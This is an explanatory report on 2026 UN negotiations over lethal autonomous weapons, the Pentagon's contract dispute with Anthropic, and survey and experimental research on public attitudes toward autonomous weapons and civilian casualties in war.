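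Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2024 a group of government experts began three years of work on the elements of a possible new agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

Much of the argument was about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appeared in CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the expert group. Judgment can end when a commander activates a weapon, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what it does. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from a group that monitors disarmament talks, records that Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful",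 while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase.

The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable.

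They also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. If the requirement meant a review before each attack, it would have stopped a drone without a link to its operator from firing on any new contact. It would not have stopped an operator with a working link from approving attacks on every unidentified aircraft, because rules on human control determine who makes the decision, not how much evidence they need.

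The text makes it harder to disguise a shoot-first rule as human target selection. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, produced by speech-recognition software, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means one that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a class and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous and falls under the text. The text would therefore cover a drone instructed to attack every aircraft that does not answer, as would the American directive.

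The drone could fall under the December draft and still be lawful. The draft allowed countries to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war, including the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions. Firing on every unidentified aircraft would break those rules, which apply with or without the draft.

The text still leaves much room for interpretation. In a statement at the same session, Turkey said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also understood the text to allow a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person had approved earlier, including for self-protection. A government could therefore argue that a person who approved the airspace in which a drone such as Turkey's Kizilelma may attack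 had already exercised all the judgment required.

### The Review Conference and its two more years

By September, 76 countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belong to the convention and make up 55% of its members. The decision fell to a Review Conference, which is held every five years and met in Geneva from 16 November.

The talks ended at 4:30 in the morning on 21 November without a mandate for a binding treaty, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war but left open whether it will be binding or optional. A group of experts will report back in 2028.

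Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The table compares some main states' positions with their earlier views on the disputed phrase.

| State | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control", 2025 | Binding rules, November 2026 |
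|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposed | Blocked formal negotiations |
| United States | Opposed | Wanted optional guidelines |
| Israel | Opposed | Resisted, according to EU diplomats |
| Britain | Supported | Resisted, according to EU diplomats |
| Germany | Supported | Preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland | Supported | Wanted rules, but softened their position at the end |

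The diplomats also named Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted rules made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Britain therefore supported human control but not a treaty on it. Its national policy may also be changing. The Financial Times reported that Britain may let AI choose targets in war, according to one line in a Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, which gives no details.

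Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. The American government also thinks automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. The argument from existing law is fairly strong for unidentified aircraft, since the duty to verify targets already forbids attacking them merely because nobody has identified them. But that duty does not specify how sure an attacker must be. Governments that want new rules reply that the law of war places duties on states and people, not machines, which may leave nobody accountable for a machine's mistake.

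Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), they warn of unlawful and indiscriminate killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. They also worry that armed forces will come to depend on these weapons before any rules exist. This concern is reasonable because governments seldom give up weapons they have built their plans around.

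The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Red Cross also wanted binding rules within a year and told governments in September that unrestricted autonomous weapons raise "serious legal, ethical and humanitarian challenges". In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as fighters and missile launchers. These weapons would then not be allowed to target civilian objects that become lawful targets only because of how the enemy uses them.

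Of all these proposals, the Red Cross's restriction would most clearly forbid a drone from firing on aircraft just because they are unidentified, since failing to answer a radio does not make an aircraft military by nature. The military drawback is that a drone could not select an airliner as a target even if an enemy were using it to carry troops. A person would have to decide whether to attack it. The restriction would also need a standard of proof, because a drone could still mistake an airliner for a bomber and treat it as a permitted target.

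## Public opinion on autonomous weapons and on wars that kill civilians

One political argument against a shoot-first rule is that shooting down a single medevac helicopter could reduce support for a country's war more than losing several drones would. Whether that is right depends on what people think of weapons that choose their own targets, whether civilian deaths turn people against a war, and whether governments respond when opinion changes. Researchers know much more about people's attitudes than about how those attitudes affect governments.

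### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American pollsters asked about autonomous weapons several times in early 2026 because of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but did not allow the military to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow broader use or lose the contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). He argued that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions.

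Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon rejected its limits on 27 February. By early March the Pentagon had formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone doesn't prove this, because a government can object to a supplier setting its rules without planning to break those rules.

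The polling company Morning Consult ran two surveys during these weeks. The first was for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The second, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), was for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group with a position in the dispute. One of ARI's vice-presidents had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, according to the group's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Change Research then polled registered voters.

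| Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 1,976 US adults (ITIF) | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| 6–8 March | 2,200 US adults (ARI) | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill? | 73% support, 12% oppose |
| 6–8 March | The same adults | Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life? | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
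| 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters (Change Research) | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |

Most Americans in these polls wanted a human in the loop. But people who accepted an AI weapon ever deciding to kill by itself outnumbered those who opposed requiring human approval by more than two to one. Some people may want human approval as the normal rule and still accept exceptions. Others may have misread the question, which began "Do you believe" but offered "agree" and "disagree" as answers.

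In ITIF's poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. But in the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, Change Research found that Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. A Republican could consistently want human approval and think that a contractor should not impose it. Still, the contrast suggests that support for human control could weaken when a party leader opposes a particular limit.

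In ITIF's poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them. None of the published questions covered incoming missiles or firing on unidentified aircraft.

### Polls in other countries

Older international polls found similar opposition. The polling company Ipsos found 56% of people opposed to fully autonomous weapons in January 2017, and 61% across 26 countries in December 2018 (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2019). Support was highest in India (50%) and opposition in Turkey (78%), though Turkey has since become one of the leading developers of armed drones.

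In a December 2020 Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, 62% opposed autonomous weapons and 21% favoured them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) presents this result as a call for political leaders to start negotiating a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll.

A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), found less hostility to autonomous weapons. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". One was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

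That system received the lowest rating of the six in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The article gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) People gave higher ratings to uses in which AI found possible targets or suggested attacks and a person still decided.

The polls do not show that opposition has faded since 2020, because their questions differed. The earlier polls asked whether people opposed a class of weapon, whereas Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system that attacked only "enemy units". That wording assumes that the system has identified its targets correctly, which is uncertain when a drone meets a silent aircraft. Jungherr and colleagues expect more principled opposition to an offensive weapon. Their survey also left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Turkey, where people have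 had more reason to think about these weapons.

People who believed that AI benefits society were much more willing to accept its military use. This belief predicted people's ratings of the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as the moral conviction that machines should never decide who dies. Support for such weapons may therefore rise or fall with people's experience of chatbots and other everyday software.

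### What changes people's minds

A poll shows how people answer one wording of a question. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, so a difference in the groups' answers should come from the detail the researchers changed.

In 2016, Michael Horowitz tested how context affects Americans' support for autonomous weapons. When he gave no context, 48% of Americans in his sample opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when he told participants that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded in a later article, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that opposition depends on context.

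Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, thought Horowitz's experiment was slanted. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she pointed out that he had tested possible advantages of the weapons but no malfunctions or civilian deaths. Horowitz replied that some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a version in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people started out opposed, and he suspected it would increase opposition.

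In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka of Charles University in Prague then tested the missing factor, mistakes. They surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about a fictional United Nations operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander had to choose between a drone whose pilot selected the targets and one whose software did. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

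With no information about the risk of mistakes, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone. When they read that both drones were equally likely to make a mistake, the odds of preferring the autonomous one (the share who preferred it divided by the share who didn't) doubled, which works out to about 13% of participants. When the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to make a mistake, the odds were another 10.24 times higher, which corresponds to about 61%. A much larger advantage in accuracy made no further significant difference.

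A separate group of 300 people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%, which helps to explain the low starting point. Much of the opposition may therefore come from an expectation of mistakes, which better technology could change. That expectation cannot explain all of it, because most people still chose the piloted drone when the risks were equal.

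Rosendorf and colleagues also told one group that identifiable officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This did not increase support for the autonomous drone, even though 57% of people in another of their surveys thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for its mistakes. A promise of punishment seems to reassure people less than evidence that mistakes will be rarer.

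*Mind over Metal*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the work to Brazil, China and Germany. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about mistakes. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support was higher in China. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, also found that some Americans' views depend on results, especially the protection of civilians, while many others hold theirs as a moral conviction.

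In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) found that the more autonomous a drone was, the less Americans blamed its operator for mistaken civilian deaths. If a drone shot down an airliner on its own, the public might well blame the officials who approved its instructions rather than the operator.

These results suggest that the public would judge a drone largely by how often it attacked the wrong target. If so, people would probably dislike a shoot-first rule, which accepts more mistakes in return for speed. But every experiment was about attacks on the ground, and participants in the one on accuracy only chose between two drones. People may also dislike a weapon and still support the war it is used in.

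### Do civilian deaths reduce support for a war?

For *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (2019), Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran four experiments with representative samples in the United States and Britain. Participants read about an imagined Western military action, and the researchers varied the number of foreign civilians who died. In every experiment, support was significantly lower when the death toll was higher. The effect was moderate, and it hardly depended on the victims' religion or on how vividly the story described them.

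Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 Americans military strikes that differed in the expected number of civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Civilian deaths affected support the most. People preferred the less deadly strike even when it was less likely to succeed, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*. Weapon type also mattered. Cyber attacks were the most acceptable and nuclear weapons the least, but the study did not include autonomous weapons.

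In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could either order a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it if it would kill two million. Even in the two-million case, close to 60% said they would approve if the president chose to use it.

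The difference probably lies in how many of the country's own soldiers would die if the civilians were spared. Sagan and Valentino's participants weighed the deaths of five Iranian civilians against the death of each American soldier in one version, and 100 in the other. Johns and Davies's scenarios did not involve such heavy losses among the country's own troops. Americans can dislike civilian deaths and still accept a huge number of them if the alternative is heavy American losses.

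A drone hunting alone over enemy territory has no crew to save, so the public has little reason to excuse its mistakes on those grounds. But if a drone guarding a crewed tanker or a city shot down an airliner during a missile raid, its government could say that waiting might have killed its own people, and many voters would probably accept that. The political consequences of a mistake therefore depend on the mission, as the military consequences do.

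Participants in the experiments on deaths usually learned the expected toll before deciding whether to support a strike, whereas the public learns about a shoot-down afterwards, often along with a denial. Voters may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a planned loss of life, but they may also refuse to believe it was a mistake. Allison and colleagues cite research by Traven and others in which Americans tended to assume that a high level of civilian harm was intentional, which further reduced their support.

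All these studies surveyed people far from the war. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai instead surveyed 2,754 men in 204 Afghan villages in early 2011, in five mainly Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strong. Asking participants openly whether they supported the Taliban or the NATO-led force could have endangered them, so the researchers asked for opinions on proposed policies, such as prison reform. They told randomly chosen participants that the Taliban or the NATO-led force backed the policy. A drop in support for a policy when the NATO-led force endorsed it indirectly showed how people felt about the force.

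*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013) found that men who said the foreign force had harmed them or their families supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching rise in support for the foreign force. The paper attributed this asymmetry to loyalty to one's own group. The researchers could not assign harm at random, so villages that suffered more may also have differed in other ways. Even so, local people may judge a foreign army's mistakes more harshly than its enemy's.

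The same shoot-down could have opposite effects in different places. Voters at home may accept the government's explanation while people living under the flight path start supporting the other side. Allied governments that lend bases or airspace also have their own voters. "Support for the war" can mean support among any of these groups, and a national poll measures only one of them.

### Does opinion change what governments do?

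Experiments suggest that public opinion can influence policymakers. Allison and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chu and Recchia in which polling data changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and work by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. These studies show that officials pay attention to public opinion, but they can't show that it has decided the course of a war, because officials in a real crisis also hear from generals, allies and the enemy.

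The protests in Iran after the loss of Flight 752 show how hard it is to tell whether public opinion changed a government's conduct. Crowds gathered on 11 January 2020, after the armed forces admitted that they had shot down the airliner, and demanded that leaders resign. Much of the anger was about the three days of denial. The admission came before the protests, so they cannot have caused it. Pressure from abroad is a likelier cause, since Canada's prime minister had said two days earlier that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile.

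The shoot-down set off public anger, but changes afterwards were limited. A military court convicted ten people in 2023, by which time the victims' families had campaigned for three years and four foreign governments were pursuing a legal claim. General Hajizadeh, whose force fired the missiles, kept his post until an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025. Some of the anger predated the crash. Two months earlier, Iranians had held huge protests over fuel prices, and security forces had killed hundreds of people.

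The evidence for a political effect is stronger in the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died, about two-thirds of them Dutch. International investigators traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for helping to bring it to the area. Russia denies involvement. Investigators never publicly identified the crew that fired, but there is no indication that the launcher targeted the plane autonomously.

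Twelve days after the crash, the European Union agreed to restrict Russian state banks' access to European capital, ban arms sales and limit exports of oil technology. Until then it had mainly sanctioned individuals and organisations, partly because several members feared for their trade with Russia. EU leaders cited the deaths of almost 300 civilians as one reason for urgent action.

But European governments were already moving toward tougher sanctions. On 16 July, the day before the crash, EU leaders had agreed to widen their sanctions, and the United States had announced restrictions on large Russian banks and energy companies. Russia's continued support for the separatists gave European governments another reason to continue. The shoot-down probably brought the tougher sanctions forward and made them easier to agree on. Public opinion's influence is much harder to establish, because the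 leaders were shocked too and might have acted the same way without pressure from voters. Separating the effect of public opinion from the leaders' own reactions would require polls from just before and after the crash and records of what ministers said to one another.

A shoot-down does not always lead to sanctions. Europe imposed none on the United States for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, even though almost as many people died as on Flight 17. The response depends partly on who fired, who died and how other governments already saw the war. Outside pressure also has limits, since Russia kept supporting the separatists after the sanctions that followed Flight 17 began.

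### One medevac helicopter against several drones

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, asked 259 Americans about a territorial dispute in which the other country had shot down one of their side's aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports that 64% would then support shooting down the next enemy military plane if the lost aircraft had a crew, but only 23% if it was a drone. The sample was small and did not represent the whole country, but the 41-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is roughly 11 points for a difference between two groups of about 130 people.

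The difference was much smaller among 263 people in India, and was not statistically significant. The institute suggests that Indians may be more used to clashes over a disputed border. So a country's history may affect how its people react to losing a machine.

Governments seem to react similarly to the Americans in the survey. Lin-Greenberg says in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that states are less likely to retaliate for a drone because they have lost "a machine but not a man or woman on board". The United States also tends not to publicise its drone losses, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), and people cannot be angry about a loss they never hear of. But the enemy would have good reason to publicise the wreck of an ambulance helicopter.

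The evidence makes the claim plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. The 2016 survey measured people's willingness to retaliate after losing one drone. Support for a war could still fall if a force lost 50 and seemed to be failing. The studies of civilian deaths did not mention medical aircraft. A military medevac helicopter may carry only soldiers and army medics. The law protects them, but voters may not regard them as civilians. An attack on a medical aircraft could shock people more than the same number of other deaths, or it could shock them less because the patients were enemy soldiers.

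An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could tell some participants that their country's drones had held fire and the enemy had destroyed one, five or 20 of them, and tell others that a drone had shot down a medevac helicopter by mistake. The stories could also vary whether a person had approved the shot and whether the government admitted the error or denied it. The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a five-point difference in support reliably. Researchers would also have to run it in allied countries, and ask participants again weeks later because anger may fade.

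Even if the claim is correct, it is a weaker argument for restraint than it sounds. Suppose that shooting down one medevac helicopter reduced public support as much as losing five drones, and that the government cared only about public support. C would then be five times H, and the drone could fire whenever an aircraft was more than 83% likely to be hostile. A government that also counted the lives on board would set the threshold much higher.

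### Should opinion influence targeting rules?

Many lawyers and officers would say that public opinion should not determine a drone's instructions. A patient is protected whether or not foreign voters care about them, and Sagan and Valentino's results show that a majority can approve of a plainly unlawful attack. Opinion also changes faster than anyone can safely rewrite those instructions. The public might favour firing on everything the day after an enemy raid, but want the drones grounded the day after an airliner crash.

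One reply is that the law gives the public a role. The Martens clause, which appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions and goes back to the Hague conventions on war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that weapons most people find abhorrent violate it. Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has by itself. Horowitz thought it too early to say that autonomous weapons violated it, because public support for them still depended heavily on context.

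Carpenter answers that conscience and opinion are different. In her 2013 survey, people who opposed autonomous weapons mostly gave moral reasons, while supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces. She argues that people who bend a principle when told their soldiers are in danger still believe in it. That is a fair criticism of polls that mention such danger in the question, but it makes researchers decide which answers count as conscience, which is awkward. Some supporters also have a moral reason, because they think a machine would kill fewer civilians than a soldier would.

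The other reply is that citizens pay for these weapons and share the consequences when they go wrong, so they are entitled to a say in how much risk their forces impose on strangers. Legislators can give them that say without putting each targeting decision to a vote, for example by requiring the armed forces, before a drone enters service, to publish how often it misidentifies aircraft. The Prague experiments suggest that this information is the most likely to change people's minds.

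Public opinion can legitimately make the rules stricter than the law requires. For example, a government might require human approval for every attack on a crewed aircraft because its voters want it. But majority support cannot release a commander from the duty to check what an aircraft is before attacking it.
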